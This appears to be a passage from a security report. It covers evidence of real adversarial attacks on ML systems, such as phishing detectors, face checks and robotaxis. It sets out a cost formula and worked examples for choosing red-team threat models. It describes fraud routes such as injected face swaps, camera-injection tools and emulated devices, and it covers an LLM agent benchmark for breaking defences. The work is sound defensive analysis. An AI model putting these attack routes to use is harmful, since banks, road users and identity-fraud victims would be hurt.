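Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk, the researchers said they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. The keyword search may have missed relevant reports, though, since a report about a fooled camera might use neither phrase.

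They then obtained records from a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, so a person had to check them. Two of them looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after viewing 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded were unlike the training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo.

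The 100 candidate pages used simple methods. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the company's name. Some pages used several of these methods, none of which requires access to the model. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture.

However, this sample could easily miss a skilled attacker, because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attacker who could calculate the best change to a page would try to make the detector confident that the page was harmless, and then nobody would have reviewed it. Apruzzese and colleagues also can't rule out that some of the 100 pages came from gradient methods, since it is extremely hard to tell a calculated change from a good guess. In the talk, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot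 prove it (yet)".

Later papers draw different conclusions from this study. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) treats the 100 pages as a sign that attackers are turning to adversarial methods. It also says that over 9,000 pages evaded the detector, but the original study says only that the detector was uncertain about them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detection software, cites the study for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software, repeating the 2022 finding without new evidence.

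The disagreement is partly about what counts as an adversarial example. Someone who blurs a logo to confuse a classifier has made one in the broad sense used in this report, so real attackers do use them. It is still unclear whether attackers calculate the changes they make. Even a systematic search doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one.

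### What an attack costs in time

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied an industry competition from 2021. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, until seven detectors gave each page a low phishing score. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982, so by query count, the usual measure in research, the winning attack was about 31 times more efficient.

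The ranking would look very different if it measured human effort. The winning pair finished on the last of the 42 days, though they spent some of that time waiting to see how others did. The third-placed entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The fourth team apparently automated its queries, which probably took little work. A criminal who can query a detector freely has no reason to save queries and would probably automate them too. Yet Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

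Automated queries are less useful against a large platform. Facebook's spam filter first checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then examines the content of a post. Many research papers study attacks on only the classifier in that last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

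### How often outsiders can reach a model

Attackers may also avoid research methods because they lack the access those methods need. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported enough access for attacks that don't require the model itself.

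The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. About 37% of respondents said none, 16% said fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, although eight of the 11 published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed a number in that range. They conclude that researchers are studying an uncommon case, but the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. About 29% of respondents gave answers that allow at least 100 queries.

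Attackers who are allowed to query a model can still fail. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than recent papers suggest. Those papers report success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

These figures describe industrial AI in general, and only 9% of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Anyone can put a sign in front of a car's camera, whatever access its maker intends to give. Respondents could report only the kinds of access they knew about. Almost half said they adapt models made by others, so an attacker may be able to download a model closely related to one that its owner considers secret. Tong and colleagues found that having such a model can make wearable attacks on face recognition several times as effective.

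### Eight cases described as real attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, re-examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world or practical attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. For each case, they asked whether the attacker had an easier alternative, whether success would have achieved the attacker's goal, and whether anyone had acted with malice.

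| Case | What happened | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text taken from the product's list of trusted files made malware look harmless | Outsiders who told the maker |
| Proofpoint spam filter | A copy of the filter helped emails get past the original | Outsiders who told the maker |
| Face recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | No known attacker |
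| Patterned paper on a hat | Face recognition failed to identify the wearer | Researchers |
| Machine translation | Queries to a service allowed others to copy its model | Researchers |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made the system accept the wrong person | Researchers |
| Chinese tax office | Stolen photographs passed a face check | Criminals |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | A competitor, according to Google |

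Of the eight attacks, only the tax fraud was a known crime. That proportion can't be generalized to all attacks, because Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. This rule probably excludes many of the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues consider typical.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies can manage the risk through the design of the wider system, without a robust model. They make an exception for the attack on Cylance's antivirus product, which anyone could buy and take apart. This gave attackers close to white-box access, and changes to the rest of the system would not have fixed the underlying problem. A car is in a similar position if a buyer can extract its model.

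### Fraud with other people's faces

In the Chinese case, a government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, who cite the *Wall Street Journal*, the criminals stole other people's photographs and used deepfakes, or artificial videos of real people, to imitate a live person's responses. This let them submit invoices under the stolen identities and obtain $77 million. They needed photographs and software that animates a face, but did not need to know how the system matched faces. The sum is uncertain without court records, since the total on false invoices can be much larger than what the criminals keep.

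Raff and colleagues suggest that the tax office could have used fingerprints, or registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key. The key seems the better remedy, because a fingerprint reader may be open to the same kind of injection attack as a camera if the attacker controls the device.

Hong Kong police have described a similar fraud from 2023. A group used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts, and used deepfakes at least 20 times to get past face recognition. The attackers again needed stolen identities and face-animation software, and they targeted lenders and banks that check customers remotely.

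Some criminals pass face checks using their own faces rather than artificial ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a New Jersey man claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names. He passed the identity checks with forged driving licences showing himself in wigs. His selfies matched the licences because both showed him. He needed convincing forgeries and his victims' personal details, and the fraud harmed them and the benefit system.

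A face matcher with higher robust accuracy would not have prevented any of these frauds, because none of them depended on the matcher mistaking one person's face for another's.

### Cones and fire

Protesters found an even simpler attack on self-driving cars. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco to protest against the expansion of robotaxi services. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cones.

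The car's perception may have been correct, because there was a cone in front of its sensors. The protesters exploited a sensible rule that a car shouldn't drive with an obstacle in front of it. The attack required a cone and a few seconds beside a stationary car, and, like knocking over a stop sign, it took no knowledge of machine learning. It put the car out of service and could block traffic, which makes it an availability attack in the NIST taxonomy.

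Later attacks on robotaxis caused more damage but required no more skill. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and set it on fire. In June 2025 people burned several Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles. Better perception would hardly have helped, since a car surrounded by people can't safely drive away even if it detects all of them.

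There appears to be no documented case of anyone outside a research team using a printed pattern to make a car run a stop sign. The projected people, hidden obstacles and altered signs described in the earlier sections were all demonstrations by researchers.

### Attacks that leave no record

The cone protesters wanted publicity, so their attack was bound to become known, but most criminals want to go unnoticed. When an impostor passes a face check, the log records a normal login by the account's owner. If an altered sign makes a car run through an empty junction, probably nobody will report it. Even after a crash, investigators would have to suspect the sign, preserve it and test it on the software the car was running at the time.

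Public records therefore probably exaggerate the share of crude attacks. If attackers carried out 100 crude attacks and 100 calculated ones, and the public learned of half the crude ones but only 1% of the calculated ones, the record would contain 50 crude attacks and one calculated attack.

But a method that many criminals used for profit would be hard to hide for years. Victims would notice missing money, and some culprits would eventually get caught, as happened in the face recognition frauds. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread use of calculated attacks, but much weaker evidence against occasional use by a skilled group, especially one that wants access rather than money.

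Attackers' past choices also reflect the defences they faced. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies keep improving only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest ones left. They advise governments, banks and model suppliers to prepare first, because their attackers have large resources or could gain unusually large rewards.

A rare attack can still justify an expensive defence if it does enough damage, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake, which an honest borrower may repay but a fraudster will move out of reach. A missed stop sign is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but an attacker could put the same pattern on many signs on the same day, while ordinary errors are less likely to coincide.

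### Whether AI tools lower the skill needed

If calculated attacks are rare because they need scarce expertise, AI systems that supply the expertise could make them more common. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with 51 implementations of published defences against adversarial images. They gave an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and correct its own work, each defence's code and paper, and asked it to produce images that defeated the defence. The benchmark also includes 24 defences simplified for a self-study course.

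An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Untidy research code may account for part of the gap. Carlini, Rando and colleagues couldn't get most of the published code to run when they were choosing defences, even after a few hours' work on each defence.

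These results date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the 21% is best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve with current tools. But a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could get someone through a locked door. The benchmark provides the defence's code, which an outsider usually lacks, and accepts image files as the final result. An attacker who needs a physical object would still have to print it, make it work in front of a camera, and get it past a liveness check or a tracker.

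Criminals already seem to use language models for simpler attacks. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes attackers who hid harmless text in emails to mislead spam filters and used language models to do this on a larger scale. The figure of one million is uncertain because it comes from Barracuda, a company that sells email security, and the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary. Researchers described a version of this trick for spam in 2005, and the Cylance attack used the same idea.

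Language models may help attackers more with scale than with the mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the cost lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious features in common, not in calculating an adversarial example. Building such a tool is largely a programming task, so language models could reduce the cost that Berlin thought was holding attackers back.

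How much cheaper preparation helps an attacker depends on the other costs. In the formula from the first section, an attack costs F + c/p on average, where F is the cost of preparation, c the cost of each attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that p is 0.1 and that AI tools cut F from $10,000 to $1,000. For a remote attack with c = $200, the expected cost falls from $12,000 to $3,000. If the attacker has to appear in person and the risk of arrest raises c to $5,000, the expected cost falls only from $60,000 to $51,000.

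AI tools also make simple attacks easier. Someone who can animate a stolen photograph has less reason to calculate a pattern for a pair of glasses, and putting a cone on a car's bonnet already took almost no effort. Even as calculated attacks become easier, they will therefore replace simple ones only where the simple ones stop working. The argument that an attack is too difficult to worry about is now weak for remote identity checks and uploaded images, where attackers can automate their attempts at little risk. It is stronger for a guarded door or a road sign, where someone still has to turn up and may get caught.

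## Choosing a threat model for a red team

A red team with six weeks and a fixed budget can try only a few of the attacks that might work on a product. Machine-learning researchers tend to try adversarial patterns and network engineers look for open ports, regardless of what the product's real attackers would do. Choosing the threat model first, in the order below, makes the tests depend less on who is on the team.

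1. Name the harm that the owner wants to prevent.
2. List the people who would want to cause it, or might cause it while pursuing something else.
3. Map every route to the harm, including routes that involve no model.
4. Estimate what each route costs the attacker and how often it would succeed.
5. Choose the routes to test by weighing those estimates against the harm.
6. Define success as an event in the whole system, before the first attempt.

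### From the harm to the routes

Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025), who draw eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 Microsoft products, also advise teams to start with the harm a system could do to people and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. Other lessons are that an attacker doesn't have to compute gradients, that red teaming differs from running a safety benchmark, and that automation widens coverage but doesn't replace human testers.

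All of those products used generative AI, so the lessons come mostly from systems that an attacker can manipulate by rewording a request. A stop-sign detector takes no such requests, so the lesson about gradients may not fully apply to it, but the advice to look beyond the model does. In one generative AI product that processed video, the Microsoft team found an outdated software component that could let a malicious upload reach the company's internal network. An identity check that accepts video could have the same flaw.

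The red team has to define the harm specifically enough for everyone to agree on whether it has happened. "The face matcher fails" is too vague, and it leaves out attacks that swap the face template. "Someone other than the named customer controls a new account" covers both matcher failures and swapped templates. The list of attackers should include people who don't want the harm, such as a protester who only wants publicity but leaves a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

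For the third step, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues offer three matrices for autonomous systems. One sets attacks against the stages of a model's life (data collection, training and use), another sets them against the layers of the system (perception, planning and control), and the third links the system's exposure to consequences such as sabotage. Where a cell is empty, a team can ask whether no attack exists or nobody has looked for one. The matrices only cover attacks on AI, so the team has to add attacks that bypass it, which it can find by working backwards from the harm. For example, a door opens when the matcher accepts a face, but also when a guard presses a button and, in many buildings, when somebody sets off the fire alarm.

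### What the attacker gains and what the defender loses

Let p be the chance that a route succeeds, G what success is worth to the attacker, and C what the attempt costs, including the risk of punishment. The attempt is worth

pG − C

to the attacker, who should choose the route with the largest value, or do nothing if every value is negative. Grosse and colleagues similarly expect attacks only where the benefit exceeds the cost. The formula also gives two thresholds. A route pays only if its chance of success is above C/G, and it attracts only attackers whose gain is above C/p.

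C should include only each attempt's share of the preparation cost. A $3,000 tool used for a thousand attempts adds $3 to the cost of each. If an attacker can repeat a route, the total value over all attempts matters more than the value of one.

The estimates will be rough, so a range is better than a single number. Raff and colleagues suggest one source of data, a thorough check of a random sample of the system's decisions. If a bank re-examines 3,000 accepted applications and finds no fraud, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one accepted application in 1,000 is fraudulent. This limit doesn't cover fraud that the examiners can't recognise or attacks that haven't started yet.

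The defender also needs to know H, the harm a successful attack causes, which can be very different from G. Suppose a thief wants a laptop worth $1,000 from an office with a face recognition door. Slipping through a fire door costs $100 and works half the time, so the attempt is worth $400 to the thief. Overwriting a stored template costs $200 and works 40% of the time, so that attempt is worth $200. The thief will choose the fire door. If a theft costs the company $2,000 in all, its expected loss is $1,000 per attempt. But an altered template database might cost the company $50,000, because it could no longer trust any login and would have to enrol everyone again. Its expected loss would then be $20,000 per attempt.

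A red team that copied the thief's choice would test only the fire door. Worse, if the company then fixed the fire door and did nothing else, the thief's best remaining route would be the database, and the expected loss per attempt would rise twentyfold. So the defender has to estimate which route attackers will take after each repair, as well as which one they prefer now. For each route, the expected loss is n × p × H, where n is the number of attempts. (A defence is worth paying for, as Grosse and colleagues point out, only if it costs less than the loss that it prevents.)

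Real attackers don't calculate this precisely. They misjudge their chances, copy one another and use the skills they already have. The formula is more useful for finding routes that almost nobody would take than for predicting which of two similar routes an attacker will choose.

### A remote identity check by phone

A bank lets new customers open an account by photographing an identity document and filming their face. The harm is that someone other than the named customer controls the account. The most likely attackers are fraudsters who want accounts for loans or for moving stolen money. The figures below are illustrative and assume that an account is worth $500 to the fraudster and that a fraudulent one costs the bank $3,000, or $1,500 if the bank can pursue a real person who let the fraudster use their name.

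| Route | Chance p | Cost C | pG − C | Bank's expected loss, pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a real person to open the account | 0.80 | $250 | $150 | $1,200 |
| Stolen document, injected face swap | 0.30 | $40 | $110 | $900 |
| Forged document with the fraudster's own photograph | 0.20 | $60 | $40 | $600 |
| Stolen document, injected video with calculated pixel changes | 0.05 | $50 | −$25 | $150 |
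| Mask or screen held in front of the camera | 0.02 | $40 | −$30 | $60 |

Paying a real person to apply ranks first for a single attempt, and no face check can stop it because the applicant is genuine. But a fraudster may find only 20 willing people, while software can submit 1,000 applications with injected face swaps. In total, the paid accounts would bring in $3,000 and cost the bank $24,000, while the face swaps would bring in $110,000 and cost the bank $900,000. The red team should therefore test injection first.

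The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes the steps in such an attack. The fraudster obtains or forges a document, makes a face swap to match it, and uses a camera injection tool to replace the phone's live picture. The fraudster also uses emulated devices and rented network addresses to keep the bank from linking the applications to one another. A red team that makes every attempt from one phone on the office network would therefore test the system against a weaker attacker than the real one.

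The Forum's researchers reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and eight injection tools discussed on criminal forums and social media up to April 2025. Three of the injection tools were free and the others cost from about $10 to $3,000, which is little per application at this scale. Quality was a bigger obstacle than price, since only five of the 17 face-swapping tools worked in real time and only three of those could feed a virtual camera. The injection tools mostly seemed unable to reliably defeat a modern check that gives unpredictable prompts and inspects the phone's software. The findings on face-swapping tools rely on the makers' claims in public documents, and both kinds of tool have probably improved since.

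iProov (2025), a company that sells identity checks, announced that its own red team had evaded mobile checks by injecting face swaps made with readily available tools, and that the MITRE ATLAS catalogue had published the case. iProov has an interest in the threat appearing serious. Its demonstration makes a chance of zero implausible but doesn't tell another bank whether its own figure is 2% or 30%.

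The formula shows how precise the bank's test has to be. At $40 per attempt and a gain of $500, the face swap pays only if it works more than 8% of the time. If 36 independent attempts all fail, the bank can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 8% for the tools it tried. The bank should count an attempt as a success only if it ends with an open account from which the red team can send money. Passing the liveness check isn't enough, since the application may still fail a later fraud check.

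The fourth row is the model-level attack, in which the fraudster films their own face and changes the pixels so that the matcher identifies them as the person on the stolen document. A face swap achieves the same match without any knowledge of the matcher, so there is little reason to calculate pixel changes. The attack would rank higher if the bank's app ran the matcher on the phone, where an attacker could extract the network. If that raised the chance of success to 0.35 and lowered the cost to $45, an attempt would be worth $130, more than a face swap.

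If better detection cut a face swap's chance of success to 0.05, the fraudster's best automated route would be the forged document, and the calculated changes would still lose money.

### A car that responds to stop signs

For a carmaker, the harm is that a car enters a junction without stopping and hits someone. The figures are again illustrative, and G is harder to state because few people would make money from this. Suppose a vandal would pay $1,000 to see cars run the sign at one junction. Then p is the chance that at least one car does so before somebody repairs the sign. The carmaker loses $100,000 on average when that happens (most cars that run the sign won't hit anyone) and $1 billion if an attacker alters the whole fleet's software.

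| Route | Chance p | Cost C | pG − C | Maker's expected loss, pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or cover the sign | 0.3 | $50 | $250 | $30,000 |
| Printed pattern, detector unknown | 0.03 | $100 | −$70 | $3,000 |
| Printed pattern, detector extracted from a car | 0.4 | $20,000 | −$19,600 | $40,000 |
| False software update to the fleet | 0.001 | $500,000 | about −$500,000 | $1,000,000 |

A vandal can remove the sign. A red team should test this attack first, because the test needs only a track and a car, with no machine learning. It also shows whether the car has a map or another way to recognise the junction. If the car stops without the sign, a pattern that hides the sign is much less of a threat.

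The false update has by far the largest expected loss per attempt, but it makes sense only for an attacker who would gain at least $500 million. A hostile government might value it that highly, even though a vandal wouldn't, so the maker can't ignore this route just because its most common attackers would. It should assign the testing to people who test the security of networks and update servers, since knowledge of object detectors won't help.

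With these figures, a printed pattern is a poor choice for the vandal because extracting the detector costs so much. If somebody published a pattern that worked on a popular model of car, the cost would fall to about $100 for printing and a ladder, and the attempt would be worth $300, more than removing the sign. This could realistically happen, because the road tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues found one vulnerable car. The pattern would also affect more passing cars if it stayed up longer than a removed sign stayed missing.

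A red team can reasonably count an attack as successful if the car crosses the stop line faster than walking pace when the sign is altered, but the same car stops for an ordinary sign on the same day. Without that comparison, the team can't tell whether the altered sign, low sun or a worn-out brake caused the failure.

### White-box access

The best argument for giving a red team the model's parameters, even when real attackers may not have them, is that the team has only weeks to find an attack. Attackers have as long as the product stays in use, and parameters that are secret today may be public next year. Access also makes a failed attack easier to interpret. If a team with full access can't make a car run a stop sign, outsiders probably can't either, whereas a team without access may have failed only because it chose the wrong substitute network.

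The opposing case is that a successful white-box attack is weak evidence of danger. Raff and colleagues class such attacks as impractical for most businesses because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the written record instead. They also cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with perfect knowledge. A company that fixes every white-box failure may spend its budget defending against attacks that nobody can carry out, without making its help desk any more secure.

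Evtimov and colleagues found that publishing a model carries a risk that publishing ordinary code doesn't, because the parameters make adversarial examples much easier to calculate. A private test avoids that risk, so it is sensible to give the team the parameters, then have it repeat each successful attack without them and report both results. The effort needed to obtain the parameters belongs in C. It is close to zero for a public network, moderate for one in a phone app and high for one on a well-protected server.

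### The likeliest attacker or the most capable

One advantage of testing the most likely attacker first is that the system's owner may have data on its attacks. A bank knows roughly how many fraudulent applications it catches, and if a repair stops a common fraud, the bank soon sees its losses fall.

The case for modeling the most capable attacker depends on rare disasters. Suppose a bank loses $3 million a year to 1,000 ordinary frauds, and a skilled group could cause a loss of $500 million. If the chance of that in any year is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million, and the skilled group deserves more attention than ordinary fraud. It deserves less if the chance is 0.1%, because the expected loss is then $0.5 million. Nobody can reliably tell 1% from 0.1% for an event that has never happened, so more data on ordinary fraud won't settle the disagreement over which attacker to model.

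A red team that imitates a capable attacker often tests only difficult attacks, so a system that passes may still be vulnerable to simple ones. A car could withstand every calculated pattern and still drive through a junction where someone has removed the stop sign. Testing against the most capable attacker would cover everyone else if that attacker could do everything that others can and the red team tried all of it. A real government agency would presumably also use a simple attack if it worked.

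That is a good reason to start with attacks that need few resources, whoever the attacker is. The rest of the budget should go to testing for harms the owner couldn't undo, even unlikely ones, such as a false update sent to every car.

### When a system test is worth its cost

The result of a system test applies only to the configuration tested. A new camera, a retrained detector or a changed rule for combining sensors can overturn it. If a product gets an update every month, and each update has a 20% chance of changing the outcome of a particular attack, the chance that a result still holds after a year is 0.8¹², or about 7%. A carmaker that pays for a week on a test track may therefore get a result that is soon out of date. System tests also allow few runs, and when the car fails, they don't show which component was at fault.

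But the results of a model-level test don't stay valid any longer, because retraining changes the model too. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining to make attackers' earlier work obsolete. Some findings of a system test stay valid through many updates because they depend on the system's design, which changes slowly. Examples are whether the car has a map of stop signs and who can write to a template database. A team can also store each attack that worked and rerun it automatically after every update, which takes much less work than the original search.

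Model-level testing is worthwhile when attackers can get the parameters, either because the network is public or because every customer owns a copy. It is also worthwhile after someone has stolen the model or its data. It also helps engineers choose between two networks before the rest of the system exists, and find the faulty component after a system test fails.

Testing the standalone model can also serve as a cheap screen. Suppose a team has 200 candidate patterns, filming one through the detector costs $20, and a track test costs $5,000. Filming all of them and track-testing the best five costs $29,000, compared with $1 million for track-testing all 200. The screen should use the miss rate just before the car has to brake, because the average miss rate barely distinguished a harmless stop-sign pattern from a dangerous one in the simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

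A fixed screen also becomes outdated as attackers adapt. Evtimov and colleagues describe a benchmark as a static threat model, in which the attacker's abilities never change. Kumar and colleagues likewise distinguish benchmarks from red teaming, and they expect that securing AI systems will never be finished. Their goal is to raise the cost of an attack above what the attacker would gain, which in the formula means making pG − C negative on every route.

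### What the frameworks and rules require

No current framework tells a red team which attacker to choose, but several cover parts of the procedure.

| Framework | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Voluntary catalogue | Techniques against AI systems and the evidence that people have used them |
| UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) | Condition of vehicle approval in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it | How the maker manages cybersecurity, with a risk assessment and tests for each vehicle type |
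| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard that many makers use to comply with R155 | A method for rating threats to a vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet in application | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems |

ATLAS helps most with listing attack routes and estimating how likely they are. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduces a maturity label for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means a red team or similar exercise has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that users can now filter the catalogue by this label and that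 updates appear monthly. The label is better for ordering the list than for shortening it, because a team that kept only the realized techniques would miss attacks that leave no record.

Much of the recent growth in the ATLAS catalogue concerns language models and AI agents. The project's first scenarios for imitating attackers involve hidden instructions to company chatbots, so they are of little use for testing a camera. Evtimov and colleagues had called for a public database of labelled videos showing objects that detectors missed or falsely detected, so that engineers could train their detectors on failures from one another's systems. ATLAS describes techniques and cases but doesn't supply that kind of data.

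R155 has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The maker must assess the risks to each vehicle type, test whether its protections work before approval, and monitor for attacks afterwards. The regulation's annex lists threats that the assessment must consider, mainly to servers, communications, software updates and the vehicle's data and code, and includes false satellite-positioning messages. A printed pattern on a road sign doesn't fit these categories well because the attacker never connects to the car. Whether the assessment covers such an attack therefore depends largely on how broadly the maker and the approval authority interpret the duty to assess risk.

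ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the closest to the procedure above. The engineer identifies what needs protection, describes threats, traces attack paths, and rates the impact and feasibility of each. The engineer may rate feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, product knowledge and opportunity that an attack needs, which together resemble C. The standard doesn't score what the attacker would gain. That makes sense for a manufacturer that can't know every attacker's motives, but it means that two equally easy attacks get the same feasibility rating even if only one would be profitable.

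ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers safety when nothing has broken, such as when a detector misses a sign in low sun. It leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A stop sign hidden by a branch therefore falls under the first standard and one hidden by a vandal's sticker under the second, although the car has the same problem in both cases. If different departments apply the two standards, each may assume that the other is testing altered signs. One series of track tests with missing, dirty and deliberately altered signs would serve both standards.

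The EU AI Act is the only one of the five that explicitly makes adversarial examples a legal concern. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behavior and, "where appropriate", to include measures against poisoned training data, altered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not set a level of robust accuracy or prescribe a threat model. Grosse and colleagues describe the Act as requiring security and vulnerability assessments, and they consider realistic threat models relevant to those assessments.

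These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

Article 15 does not apply directly to either of the two worked cases. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as the bank's face check does. The EU's vehicle approval law covers cars, and the Act's requirements apply to them only when the Commission includes those requirements in rules made under that law. A camera that searches a crowd for people on a watchlist is on the high-risk list, so its provider has until December 2027 to comply.
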